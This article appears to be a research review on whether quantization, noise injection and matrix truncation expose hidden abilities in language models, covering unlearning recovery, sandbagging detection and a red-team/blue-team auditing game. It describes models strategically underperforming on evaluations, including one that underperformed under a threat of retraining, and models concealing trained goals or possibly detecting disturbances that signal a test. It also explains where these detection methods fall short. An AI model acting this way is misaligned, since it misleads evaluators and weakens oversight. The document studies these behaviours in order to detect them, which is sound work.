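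*DurableUn* (2026) found a similar problem on TOFU, a benchmark in which models learn and then forget facts about invented authors. Of seven methods, the one that forgot best at full precision was also the most fragile, with an 18.9-fold recovery at 4 bits. Accuracy on the facts the model was meant to keep hardly changed. But a ratio can be large because the starting score was close to zero. The experiment also used a single random seed and simulated 4-bit rounding in the small matrices that LoRA adds to a model, so it doesn't show how often ordinary quantized models recover forgotten facts.

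Larger surveys of unlearned models have found more mixed results. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) quantized models to 4 bits to check whether tests of unlearning stay reliable. On a scale where higher means more stable, ROUGE scored 0.93, and scores showed no distinctive pattern of jumping after quantization. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) ran a similar check on 150 unlearned models. Many of the models that had kept most of their general performance scored lower on ROUGE and on a text extraction test after 4-bit quantization.

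The two sets of results can both be right. Rounding an unlearned model can undo small edits, which brings the forgotten text back, but it also damages any knowledge the weights still contain. The original Harry Potter model lost 14.5 points from rounding alone. If unlearning made large edits, or left little to recover, the damage would outweigh the recovery and the score would fall. A survey of many methods and training settings will therefore find less recovery on average than an experiment with very small edits.

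*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that the forgetting of particular texts was much less stable under quantization than the removal of knowledge tested by WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Zhang and colleagues' results on RWKU, which tests whether models can forget famous people, varied by unlearning method. With gradient ascent, the score on questions rose from 27.6 to 49.3 after 4-bit quantization, while the original model scored 76.4. With NPO, it rose only from 36.1 to 42.7.

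The same test included a model trained to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about these people. Its scores suggest that this training suppressed the model's knowledge of them rather than erasing it.

| RWKU test | Original, 16 bits | Trained to refuse, 16 bits | Trained to refuse, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in blanks | 85.9 | 76.6 | 66.6 |
| Answering questions | 76.4 | 25.7 | 47.3 |
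| Prompts designed to get around the training | 77.7 | 34.2 | 66.9 |

The model could still fill in most of the blanks at full precision, so it had kept the knowledge. A tester who had tried this test first would not have needed to compress the model to find that out. Rounding lowered the fill-in-the-blank score by ten points but nearly doubled the other two scores. The simplest explanation is that rounding damaged the knowledge a little and the habit of refusing much more. Random noise might have a similar effect on a model that underperforms deliberately.

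A behaviour that appears only after quantization is not always a trace of earlier knowledge, because someone can also have planted it deliberately.

### Unlearning designed to survive rounding

Researchers have since tried to make unlearning hold at low precision. Mishra and Mehreen's method, QUAIL, adds a penalty during unlearning whenever the model's token scores stay too close to the original's:

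(1/K) Σₖ max(0, 0.5 − |z′ₖ − zₖ|)

Here zₖ is the original model's score for token k on the text to forget, z′ₖ is the unlearned model's score, and K is the number of tokens. The penalty disappears once every score has moved by at least 0.5. Mishra and Mehreen argue that moving the scores this much requires weight changes large enough to cross rounding boundaries.

The argument has a gap, because millions of tiny changes can add up to a large change in the scores. Ordinary unlearning works this way, which is why rounding can undo it. Raising every score by 0.5 could also avoid the penalty while leaving all the probabilities unchanged.

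The results on the news articles do not support the method either. Without the penalty, the unlearned model scored 24.4 on continuing the articles at 4 bits. Mishra and Mehreen tried ten settings of the penalty, which gave scores from 24.2 to 37.0, and nine were worse than no penalty. The original model scored 36.2 at 4 bits, so some of these models had recovered everything they were supposed to forget. The paper recommends one setting partly because it nearly eliminated privacy leakage at full precision. Privacy leakage measures whether an outsider can tell that the model trained on the articles, and at 4 bits it returned to the original model's level.

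*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produced better results. The method first looks for the layers that contribute most to recalling facts. The researchers disturb the model's input until it gives a wrong answer, then restore one part of its internal activity at a time to see which parts bring the right answer back. They then train one matrix in each of a few of these layers, so that the hidden states for the unwanted text point in a different direction from before. They also remove the parts of each update that would most affect the text to keep.

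Fang and colleagues checked the result with several attacks, including quantization. When they rounded the unlearned models to 4 bits, the score for continuing the novels rose only from 0.05 to 1.56, and the score for the news articles fell from 8.71 to 7.90. On WMDP, three models from different families averaged between 26% and 28% at full precision and between 25% and 28% at 4 bits. Guessing would give 25%. Fang and colleagues were testing their own method and did not quantize rival methods, so an independent test would be useful.

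KUDA may also have trained its model to answer questions about the articles badly, rather than only removing its knowledge of them. At full precision, the model scored 0.26 on these questions, while a model that had never read the articles scored 33.3. Some of the knowledge could therefore still be there, but rounding would not reveal it if KUDA's edits were too large to be rounded away.

Relearning speed is a second way to check whether knowledge survived, similar to the savings that psychologists measure when people relearn something they have forgotten. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, trains an unlearned model and a model that never saw the forgotten material on the same examples and schedule. If the unlearned model improves faster, some of the material probably survived. The benchmark also includes a quantization test. Using both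 tests would help catch an unlearning method that resists one kind of recovery but not the other.

Other approaches try to keep the text forgotten when the weights change slightly. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights where the model would still have forgotten the text at all nearby values, so that rounding does not bring it back. It reports a substantial improvement from perturbing only about 0.1% of the parameters. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* still allowed some recovery on the news articles. The model's score on questions about them rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 at 4 bits, but a model retrained without the articles scored 35.4 at the same precision, so by that standard the recovery was harmless.

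### Removing part of a matrix

In the unlearning experiments, researchers had trained the model to hide or lose an ability. Compression may also help a model that has had no such training. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma et al., 2023) reported such gains with LASER, a method that simplifies selected weight matrices instead of rounding them or deleting individual weights.

LASER relies on the fact that any matrix W is a sum of simple pieces, which a standard calculation called singular value decomposition can find and rank by size:

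W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one pattern in the input, v, and produces one pattern in the output, u, with strength σ. For example, a matrix that triples its first input and copies its second has two pieces, with strengths of 3 and 1. Keeping only the stronger one leaves the first output unchanged and sets the second to zero. LASER keeps the strongest fraction ρ of the pieces. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns has up to 4,096 pieces, so a ρ of 0.01 keeps 40.

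A model can improve after losing most of a matrix. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024), a later study of the effect, reports that the best ρ was below 0.2 for many datasets and that the gains came from feed-forward matrices in relatively deep layers. When LASER corrected an answer, the full model had often predicted a generic word. Suppose a model continues "The capital of Peru is" and ranks "the" first and "Lima" second. If the weaker components of a late matrix mainly raise the scores of common words, removing them could move "Lima" into first place. In such cases the full model had only ranked the right answer too low, and it could probably have produced that answer if someone had sampled several times.

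Some of this improvement may come from the form of the answer. "The capital of Peru is the city of Lima" is correct, but a test that checks only the next word marks "the" as wrong. A prompt with a worked example showing that the answer should be a name might help the intact model as much as LASER does. Comparing the two would show whether removing the pieces brings out anything that a better prompt would not.

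### Could the search explain the gain?

Another problem with LASER is that its users have to choose a layer, a matrix and a value of ρ, and the best layer differs between tasks. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* describes how Sharma and colleagues searched for the best settings for each model and dataset. This problem hardly affects the unlearning experiments, because Zhang and colleagues applied standard rounding methods and did not need to look for one that worked.

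Searching through many compression settings can produce a gain even if none of them helps. If each setting flips 150 answers at random on a 1,000-question test, the standard deviation of the change is again about 1.2 points. The best of 100 independent settings would be expected to gain about 2.5 standard deviations, or 3 points, by luck. A tester who chose that setting and reported its score on the same questions would appear to have found a hidden ability.

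The pattern of results is some evidence that the gains were not luck. Sharma and colleagues found that where LASER helped, accuracy usually rose steadily as they removed more pieces and then fell. Removing the matrix completely was sometimes better than leaving it intact, but worse than keeping the right number of pieces. Independent random changes would make accuracy jump around more. However, two models that differ by only a few pieces will give mostly the same answers, so a lucky gain at one setting could also appear at nearby settings.

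The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of questions and measure the gain on another. A gain on the second set is good evidence that the ability was already in the model, because the search can add very little information. Choosing one of 1,000 settings conveys at most about 10 bits, far too few to store the answers to hundreds of new questions. The full model should also be given the questions used in the search, for instance as worked examples in its prompt. Otherwise the test compares a model adapted to the task with one that isn't.

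The same caution applies to reading answers from earlier layers with the logit lens. Zhou and colleagues used this method to see other tokens overtake right answers in 4-bit models. If this also happens in a full-precision model, skipping the last layers could reveal an answer that the model doesn't normally give.

But a model with 32 layers can give up to 32 answers to each question. Counting a question as solved if any layer ranks the right answer first is like giving the model 32 attempts. A fair test would use other questions to choose one layer in advance, then compare its accuracy with the last layer's. Even then, the earlier layer might do better only on questions where the last layer ranks a generic word first, and worse on all the others.

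## Adding noise to expose deliberate underperformance

Random noise can sometimes expose a model that scores badly on purpose, just as rounding can undo unlearning. Researchers use "sandbagging" to mean strategic underperformance on an evaluation, by a model or its developer. A developer might train a model to hide a dangerous ability so that regulators don't restrict it. A model might also score badly because its prompt links a high score to an unwanted outcome.

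Noise injection, also called fuzzing, adds small random numbers to a model's weights or internal activations. The tester needs a set of questions, an answer key and permission to change the model, but doesn't need worked solutions or knowledge of how the model hides its ability.

### Why the habit might break before the skill

Suppose a model withholds its chemistry answers. It will get the salt question right under noise only if the noise spares the calculation and breaks the withholding. If the calculation survives on a share s of the questions and the withholding survives on a share w, independently of each other, the score is roughly

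s × (1 − w)

leaving out lucky guesses. Without noise, both shares are 1 and the score is zero. If noise lowers s to 0.9 and w to 0.4, the score rises to 54%. If it damages the skill first, so that s is 0.4 and w is 0.9, the score is only 4%.

In an honest model, w is zero from the start, so noise should only lower the score, apart from small random gains like those Dutta and colleagues saw when they added noise to Llama-3-8B. A large rise therefore needs an explanation. The absence of a rise is much weaker evidence of honesty, because the withholding may be as robust to noise as the skill.

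### Five hundred noisy copies

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this idea on eight models with roughly 4 to 120 billion weights. To every weight they added a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, whose standard deviation, σ, sets the typical size of these numbers. They raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, stopping there because the models became incoherent at higher values. They did this with five different sets of random numbers, so each test meant scoring about 500 noisy copies of the model.

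Their main measure is the improvement ratio:

improvement ratio = best score under noise / score without noise

A model that scores 40% without noise and 60% at its best noise level has a ratio of 1.5. Tice and colleagues calculated the ratio for each of five seeds and kept the highest.

The sweep is necessary because models need different amounts of noise. On MMLU, the largest ratio came at a σ of 0.0004 for Mistral-7B and 0.0012 for Llama-3-8B. In some experiments, the researchers added noise to small LoRA matrices instead of the full weights, which is faster. They converted noise levels between the two methods with a formula that rests partly on an assumption, but the methods gave similar results on the one model used to compare them.

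They tested three kinds of underperformance. In the first, the prompt simply told the model to get many answers wrong.

The second used password-locked models, like those Hofstätter and colleagues built. These imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained the password. The password contains no information that helps with the task, so any gain from adding it must come from ability the model already had. Researchers can therefore measure the hidden ability directly, which makes these models useful for testing detection methods.

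The third kind gave the model an incentive to underperform but no instruction to do so. Mistral Large was told to do its best on school mathematics, but one of the files it read before answering contained a developer's note that a model that did too well at arithmetic would not be deployed and would have its arithmetic knowledge removed. In the control, the threat in the note was further training if the model did too badly.

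### What the noise restored

The table gives a selection of the results. Each row compares a model's ratio when it answered normally with its ratio when it underperformed.

| Model | Test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio, normal | Ratio, underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K (word problems) | Prompt | 1.14 | 1.80 |
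| Phi-3-medium | AI2 (school science) | Prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, quantized | AI2 | Prompt | 1.00 | 2.74 |
| Mistral-7B | WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | GSM8K | Incentive | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The ratio was higher for the underperforming version in all 24 comparisons, including those not in the table. The effect did not depend on a rare lucky seed, because the underperforming version needed only a single seed to beat the normal version's highest ratio across all seeds in 82% of trials, though in only 61% for Llama-3-8B.

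The prompts that asked for wrong answers were longer than the normal ones, so Tice and colleagues also tried prompts that differed in a single number, the maximum percentage of answers Llama-3-8B should get right. The model's best score was about 75%. For every limit below 70%, noise raised its score by more than 10%.

Mistral Large is the most interesting case because it was neither instructed nor specially trained to underperform. It scored 66.6% on 30 problems without noise and 100% at its best noise level. The test was small, and the researchers lacked the resources for enough runs to report error bars, but luck is unlikely to explain the gain. If the noisy copies had still been right two thirds of the time on average, a given copy would have had at most about a five-in-a-million chance of getting all 30 problems right. Even with 500 copies, the chance of at least one doing so would have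 been less than 1 in 300.

The model also returned to full performance without noise when the researchers deleted a phrase telling it that its answers were being monitored. A tester could therefore have found the hidden ability more easily by varying the wording of the prompt. Noise would be more useful for exposing underperformance that persists when the prompt is reworded.

*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a smaller replication done as a student project, told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do badly on 350 GSM8K problems and added noise with ten seeds at five levels. The score rose for some seeds. The model had mostly underperformed by answering straight away without working through the problem, and its accuracy correlated closely with how often it did this. So in this model, the noise largely restored the habit of writing out the steps. Forcing the model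 to write them out might also have raised the score.

The replication also found that a small amount of a particular noise pattern could lower the score while a larger amount raised it. A tester who tried only one noise level could easily miss the effect.

### A classifier with 96% accuracy

Tice and colleagues then tested whether the ratio alone could identify a sandbagging model. They used XGBoost, a method that combines simple decision trees, and tested it on each model after training it on all the others. It classified 96.2% of cases correctly with five seeds and about 85% with one.

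The classifier mostly has to find a cut-off between the ratios of normal and underperforming models, and the gap is narrow. The highest average ratio for a normal model was 1.143, for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, and the lowest for an underperforming one was 1.178, for the same model on WMDP. The classifier was accordingly least accurate on Llama-3-8B and one other model, at 90%.

About half of the cases in the experiment were sandbagging, which would be unusually high in practice. If one model in a hundred sandbags and the classifier is wrong 4% of the time about both honest and sandbagging models, then among 10,000 models it would correctly flag 96 and wrongly flag 396. About four in five of the flagged models would be honest.

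The honest cases were also easier to classify correctly. They were the same models with a prompt that asked for accurate answers, so they generally started from higher scores. A model that starts at 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11, while one that starts at 30% can have a much higher ratio, and the best of its 500 noisy scores will be somewhat above its starting score by luck alone. The experiment doesn't show how often the classifier would wrongly flag an honest model that is bad at the task.

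### Is a ratio of ten a sign of skill?

Random guessing could explain Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.286, which looks like the clearest success in the study. No score can exceed 100%, so the model must have started below 10%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. The prompt for the Phi-3 models had asked them to get the vast majority of questions wrong. If noise made such a model ignore both the instruction and the question, its answers would become random and its score would rise to 25%. A rise from 2.4% to 25% would give a ratio of about 10.3 even if the model knew no science.

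The published table gives ratios without the scores behind them, but one can work backwards from this ratio. The test was a subset of 100 questions, and the ratio is an average over five repeats. If the score without noise was the same each time, the only pair of scores that fits is 7% without noise and an average best score of 72% with it. A score of 72% is far above guessing, so the noise probably did bring out real knowledge in this case.

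The score of 7% would itself have been strong evidence of hidden knowledge, because random guessing on 100 four-option questions would produce seven or fewer correct answers about three times in a million. The tester would first have to check that the model had given valid answers, since a model that replies with something other than A, B, C or D also scores below chance. In that case, noise that only restored the right format would raise the ratio too.

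Other ratios in the study are harder to interpret. The password-locked Mistral-7B had a ratio of 3.12 on WMDP, which also uses four options. That ratio could come from accuracy rising from 20% to 62%, which would show hidden knowledge, or from 8% to 25%, which would only bring the model up to the level of random guessing.

GSM8K requires the model to write a number, so guessing scores close to zero and any clear rise probably reflects skill. But the ratio is a poor measure of how much skill the noise restored. DeepSeek-Math-7B's ratio of 5.0 could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, and its standard error was 1.7. To measure how much of the ability returned, a tester needs the scores with and without noise, the score for guessing, and the score with the password.

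### Rounding did not remove the behaviour

One model in the study, a quantized Llama-3.1-70B, was already weakened by compression. It still underperformed when its prompt told it to, and adding noise then raised its score. On 100 science questions, its score with noise was 2.737 times its score without noise, which fits only one pair of whole-number scores, 52% and 19%. The 52% score is well above guessing, but it comes from a single test.

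The paper is inconsistent about how heavily the model was quantized, which affects how to interpret the result. The text describes an 8-bit model, but the reference list cites a copy that AWQ had rounded to 4 bits. If the largest weight in a group is 0.08, the step at 4 bits is 0.08/8 = 0.01, and the rounding errors have a standard deviation of about 0.0029, well within the range of noise that the researchers tested. At 8 bits, the step is sixteen times smaller and the standard deviation is about 0.0002, near the bottom of the range. If the model had 8-bit weights, it's hardly surprising that rounding left the behaviour intact. If it had 4-bit weights, the behaviour survived a disturbance about as large as some of the noise that exposed it in other models.

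In both cases, the model underperformed because of an instruction in the prompt. It kept underperforming after quantization, which shows that it could still follow instructions. A habit learned in training might react differently. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 4-bit rounding weakened a model's trained habit of claiming not to know about famous people.

### The UK audit

The results for noise look much weaker in an experiment with more carefully hidden abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at AISI and two partner organisations split into a red team and a blue team. The red team prepared five models: three honest ones and two that were password-locked and imitated a weaker model on some tasks. The blue team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made them.

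The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, varying the prompts and using probes for signs of deception in hidden states. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models. The table gives the team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had made | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
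| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits of phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, made to look large | 95% | 95% |

The team's initial verdict was right only for Oak, and its final verdicts were right only for Cedar and Maple. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the probabilities the team gave are probably more extreme than its real beliefs. Yew shows how easily a model that isn't deliberately underperforming can attract suspicion. It was an 8-billion-weight model with 300 extra layers that passed their input on unchanged, so it looked like a 73-billion-weight model but performed like an 8-billion-weight one.

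Taylor and colleagues tested noise after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 2% of the time (p = 0.018), so noise probably had some extra effect on sandbagging.

The difference is too small to identify sandbagging on a particular task. The ratios had standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. If they followed bell curves, a ratio from a sandbagged task would exceed one from an ordinary task only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on two tests when it was sandbagging, but noise often raised its score somewhat even when the prompt contained the password.

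Taylor and colleagues conclude that adding noise can sometimes reveal tasks on which a model could do better, but that it doesn't distinguish sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation, where an honest model performs below its best because of the prompt or format. That distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a developer or a model is being deceptive, though it may not matter much to a tester who only wants to know what the model can do.

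The ratios were smaller than in the earlier study partly because the models had less hidden ability. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by only 13 percentage points. If its score without the password had been 40%, restoring all the hidden ability would have given a ratio of 1.33. A model that starts near zero can have a much higher ratio for the same gain in points.

How a model learns to underperform probably matters too. When Taylor and colleagues simply told models to underperform, noise gave typical ratios of about 2. Following such an instruction takes an extra step on each question, which noise can disrupt. A model trained to imitate a weaker one may have no such step. Tice and colleagues' high ratios for password-locked models don't fit this explanation well, but they may reflect low starting scores or cruder training.

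### One correct demonstration

Training worked much better than noise in the audit. The blue team took one transcript in which a stronger model solved a task correctly, trained the suspect model on it many times, and measured the change in its score on the whole test. This restored both sandbagging models to full performance on the tasks where they had been holding back. The researchers discovered this about Oak only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time to train it on a hacking exercise.

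One transcript can't contain the solutions to a whole test of varied questions, so most of the gain must have come from ability the model already had. Tic-tac-toe is an exception because the opponent always made the same replies, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the transcript. Many models reached nearly 100% this way. This doesn't count as a latent capability, because the procedure supplied the answer.

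Training also did more than remove the lock. It raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by 13, and it always left Cedar with a higher score than the password did. The gain from training would therefore have been a poor estimate of how much ability was hidden in either model.

Honest models sometimes improved too. Taylor and colleagues report a gain of 10 points for Baobab on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The small Llama model that the blue team used as a trusted reference gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The blue team had hoped a single example would not be enough to help an honest model, and these gains made it harder to interpret the gains in other models.

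The demonstration has to come from the right task. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, because Cedar sandbagged on many tasks and the training reduced its sandbagging in general. Oak sandbagged only on hacking, and training it on other tasks left its hacking score almost unchanged. This requirement is a serious limitation for research and other open-ended tasks, where nobody may have a correct solution to demonstrate.

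The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals, which reflect a model's willingness to answer rather than its ability, fell almost to zero, but scores on the other tests generally declined.

Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform to serve their own goals. Such a model might perform well whenever it appeared to be in training and go back to underperforming elsewhere. The audit also can't show how often the training would succeed in general, because the final game included only two sandbagging models, both made from the same Llama model.

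### Secrets and longer answers

When a model hides a skill by sandbagging, a tester with an answer key can see whether adding noise brings the skill back. Noise might also bring out information that a model withholds in conversation, but the tester would have no answer key and would have to decide which of many strange replies are true.

In an informal series of experiments, a researcher added noise to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion weights. The model answered a mathematics question after seeing examples in which a small square marked the right option. It usually chose whichever option had the square, but when asked to explain its choice, it usually didn't mention the square. With noise, it mentioned the square more often. It never mentioned squares when the prompt had none, so the noise wasn't producing the word at random.

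Noise worked less well when the hidden behaviour took many tokens to write. On 32 competition problems, it did not improve a password-locked mathematics model's results under greedy decoding, and even the best of 100 noise patterns improved them only slightly under sampling. The researcher then trained the model on correct answers it had produced under noise, hoping to make these rare successes reliable, but the noise never made this training more effective.

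This doesn't contradict the gains that Tice and colleagues found on GSM8K, because they added noise to the weights rather than the activations and used easier problems. Errors from noise can also build up over a long solution, as errors from compression do.

A separate audit added noise to a model that researchers had trained to pursue a goal and keep quiet about it. When they asked what might explain its odd behaviour, it revealed the goal in about 0.7% of replies at the best noise level, compared with 0.1 to 0.2% without noise. That is roughly a fivefold increase, but an investigator who didn't already know the goal would still have to pick out about seven revealing replies in every 1,000.

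One member of that audit suggested that the training had given the model something like a reflex against mentioning the goal. Noise may disrupt a reflex less than a plan that the model has to work out each time. This would also explain why noise had less effect on the trained models in the UK audit than on prompted ones, but nobody has tested the idea directly. The researchers tried only one way of adding noise, so other settings might have worked better.

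### Can a model tell that it has been disturbed?

A test for deliberate underperformance is less useful if the model can recognise the test. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero, an AI safety organisation, found that models can detect these disturbances. They used four models with 8 to 32 billion weights, from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families.

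Researchers showed a model two sentences, added noise to its activations while it processed one of them, and asked which sentence they had disturbed. Without noise, the models did no better than chance. With enough noise, the models were right about 80% of the time or more, and the two Qwen models reached 100%. Results were similar for dropout, which sets some activations to zero and which developers have often used in training.

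To check whether noise made the models choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question was, the researchers asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. The right answer was the undisturbed sentence half the time, so a model that always picked the disturbed one would score 50%. Over a range of noise levels, the models detected the noise and still answered more than 95% of these questions correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B that range was only 0.010 to 0.011, so the control is much more convincing for the other models.

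Telling noise from dropout was harder. Only Qwen3-32B showed signs of doing it without examples, and its answers depended heavily on the labels. At the strongest noise level in the usable range, it chose "noise" over "dropout" for 15.5% of the noisy sentences, up from 4.3% at the weakest. When the options were "jitter" and "masking", it chose "jitter" for 89.6% of them. Unrelated pairs of labels, such as "rotation" and "permutation", did not produce the same pattern. Both Qwen models improved after one or two labelled examples.

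Fornasiere and colleagues are concerned that a model could use such signals to tell training from ordinary use. A sandbagging model might similarly treat noise as a sign that someone is testing it and continue to underperform. Their experiments don't show this happening. The researchers asked the models directly about the disturbance and didn't test whether a model would notice it unprompted or change its behaviour as a result.

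They also disturbed the activations for a single sentence, so the model could compare that sentence with the undisturbed rest of the prompt. Tice and colleagues changed the weights, which affects every token the model reads. This leaves the model no undisturbed text for comparison, and the noise may damage whatever it would use to make the comparison.

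## How to design an evaluation that finds hidden ability

A tester who sees a compressed model fail rarely knows whether the missing answers are lost, demoted, suppressed or cut short. Each method described so far helps with some of these causes, and combining them can rule out explanations that a single method leaves open. The procedure below starts with the checks that need the fewest resources, because they sometimes make the more demanding ones unnecessary.

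| Step | What it can identify | Control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the model, precision and budget | Faults in the test, and answers that hit a limit | A second run of the original | Record-keeping and one extra run |
| Ask both models the same questions | Which answers are missing, but not why | A model never taught the material | One answer per question from each model |
| Change the answer format | Demoted answers, or suppressed ones if the score is below chance | Random guessing | Writing good wrong options |
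| Draw many samples | Demoted answers | The original's own failures | 10 to 100 times as many answers |
| Raise the compute budget | Answers cut short | The original with the same budget | Doubles with each doubling of the limit |
| Attempt a small repair | Demoted or suppressed answers; if it fails, possibly lost ones | Training data without the answers | Access to the weights, and some training |
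| Sweep precision or noise | Suppressed answers | A benign reference model | Often hundreds of runs |

### Fixing the conditions

The tester needs to record the model file, the compression method and its calibration data, the software, the prompt, the decoding rule, the tools, the number of attempts and the token limit. A label such as "4-bit" isn't precise enough, because many such files keep some parts of the model at higher precision. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) calculated the true average by dividing the total size of the stored weights by their number. A copy of Qwen3.6-27B labelled 2-bit averaged 2.8 bits per weight, and one labelled 4-bit averaged 5.2. The 4-bit LLaMA-3.1-8B file that von Rad and colleagues measured averaged about 5.8 bits, judging by its size.

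Running the original model twice under the same conditions shows how many answers change without compression. The log should also record which answers were cut off at the token limit.

### Pairing the questions

Both models should answer the same questions, so that the tester can count the answers lost and gained as well as the change in the score. McNemar's test is a standard way to judge the result. It uses only the questions whose outcome changed and calculates how often fair coin tosses would split them at least as unevenly. Suppose a change to the prompt raises a model's score by 10 points on 100 questions. If 12 answers became right and 2 became wrong, coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. If 25 became right and 15 became wrong, the gain is still 10 points, but coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

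Taylor and colleagues used this test to set the rules of the UK audit. A model counted as sandbagging only if the password raised its score by at least 10 points on some task and the increase was statistically significant on 100 samples.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, used a more general paired test. They compared 50 quantized models with their originals on 13 sets of questions about social bias. If quantization made no difference, it wouldn't matter which of two paired answers came from which model. So they swapped the answers at random 1,000 times and counted how often the swaps produced a change in the bias score as large as the real one. About 17.8% of the changes were statistically significant, but only 11.4% remained so after correcting for the number of tests. A tester who compares many models on many tasks needs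 the same correction.

The comparison also needs a model that never learned the material, because a model can answer some questions from general knowledge. The retrained models in the Harry Potter experiments served this purpose. Few developers can afford to train a large model twice, but if the developer added the material late in training, a version saved before then may be enough.

### Changing the format and drawing samples

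Testing in a single format can get the direction of an effect wrong, as well as its size. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) measured stereotypes both from the probabilities a model gave to sentences and from the answers it wrote. When AWQ reduced Llama-3.1-8B to 3 bits, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence of a pair 66.7% of the time, down from 73.4% (50% means no preference). But its bias score on written answers to ambiguous questions rose from 3.8 to 13.0. The paper attributes the apparent improvement to a general loss of certainty, because the compressed model gave lower probabilities to both kinds of sentence.

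The most useful formats for finding hidden abilities are written answers and multiple-choice questions with plausible options. The wrong options should come from the same source as the right one, so that the model can't find the answer by matching words. The minimum baseline for multiple choice is the score expected from random guessing.

A tester who samples several answers to each question should set the pass mark in advance. Suppose a question counts as recovered if at least 5 of 20 samples are right. A model that guesses a written answer correctly 2% of the time would pass on about one question in 26,000. On four-option questions, a model guessing at random would pass about 59% of the time, so this rule is useless for them.

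Evaluators can also use the original model's failures as a control, as Wen and colleagues did. If the compressed copy recovers its missing answers much more often than the original corrects its failures, the missing answers probably differ from ordinary mistakes.

### Raising the budget and attempting a repair

The tester can double the token limit until nearly every answer finishes and a further doubling raises the score by less than the margin of error. If many answers still stop at the limit, the model may lack compute even when its score is flat. If answers use all the tokens allowed, each doubling uses more tokens than all the earlier runs combined. Rerunning only the failures uses fewer tokens but gives the model a second attempt at those questions, so the tester should also rerun them at the old limit to see how many it gets right by chance.

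When an evaluation uses training to repair a weakened model, the training data must leave out the answers to the test questions. A model that never learned the material should receive the same training, because its gain shows how much the training teaches rather than restores. In the UK audit, one correct demonstration sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a gain alone doesn't prove that a model was suppressing an ability.

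A failed repair is weaker evidence that an ability is gone than a successful repair is that the ability remains. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives two reasons why training on demonstrations might not bring out an ability. The model might do the task better with a strategy no human would use than by imitating people, or the training might need more examples than the tester has. An answer that none of the steps recovers is therefore better labelled "not recovered" than "lost".

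### The best of 500 runs

A noise sweep tests many noisy copies of a model and reports the best score, which is higher than the model's true accuracy even if noise never helps. Suppose the true accuracy is 50% and each copy independently answers 100 questions. The scores have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. On average, the best of 500 scores will be about three standard deviations above the mean, near 65%. Chance alone therefore produces an improvement ratio of about 65/50, or 1.3.

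The next table shows how this bias depends on the test.

| True accuracy | Questions | Independent runs | Expected best score | Ratio from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 5 | 56% | 1.12 |
| 50% | 100 | 500 | 65% | 1.30 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 55% | 1.10 |
| 20% | 100 | 500 | 33% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 100 | 500 | 98% | 1.09 |

A low starting score therefore gives luck more room to raise the ratio.

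Noisy copies of one model answer the same questions and often give the same answers, so real runs are not independent. Suppose a model always gets 40 of the 100 questions right, always gets another 40 wrong and has a 50% chance on each of the last 20. Its average is still 50%, but the best of 500 runs would score only about 57%, for a ratio of 1.13. The honest models that Tice and colleagues tested with about 500 noisy copies each had average ratios between 1.00 and 1.143, so subtracting a bias of 0.3 would overcorrect their results.

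The tester has to measure the correct amount, and can do so by running the same sweep on a benign reference model that starts from a similar score, with the same questions and the same number of copies. A ratio of 1.5 from a starting score of 20% could be luck, and most of the ratios in the UK audit were even smaller. Tice and colleagues argue that the gains from sandbagging are distinctive enough to make this comparison unnecessary, which may be true of a ratio of 5 on problems that are hard to guess.

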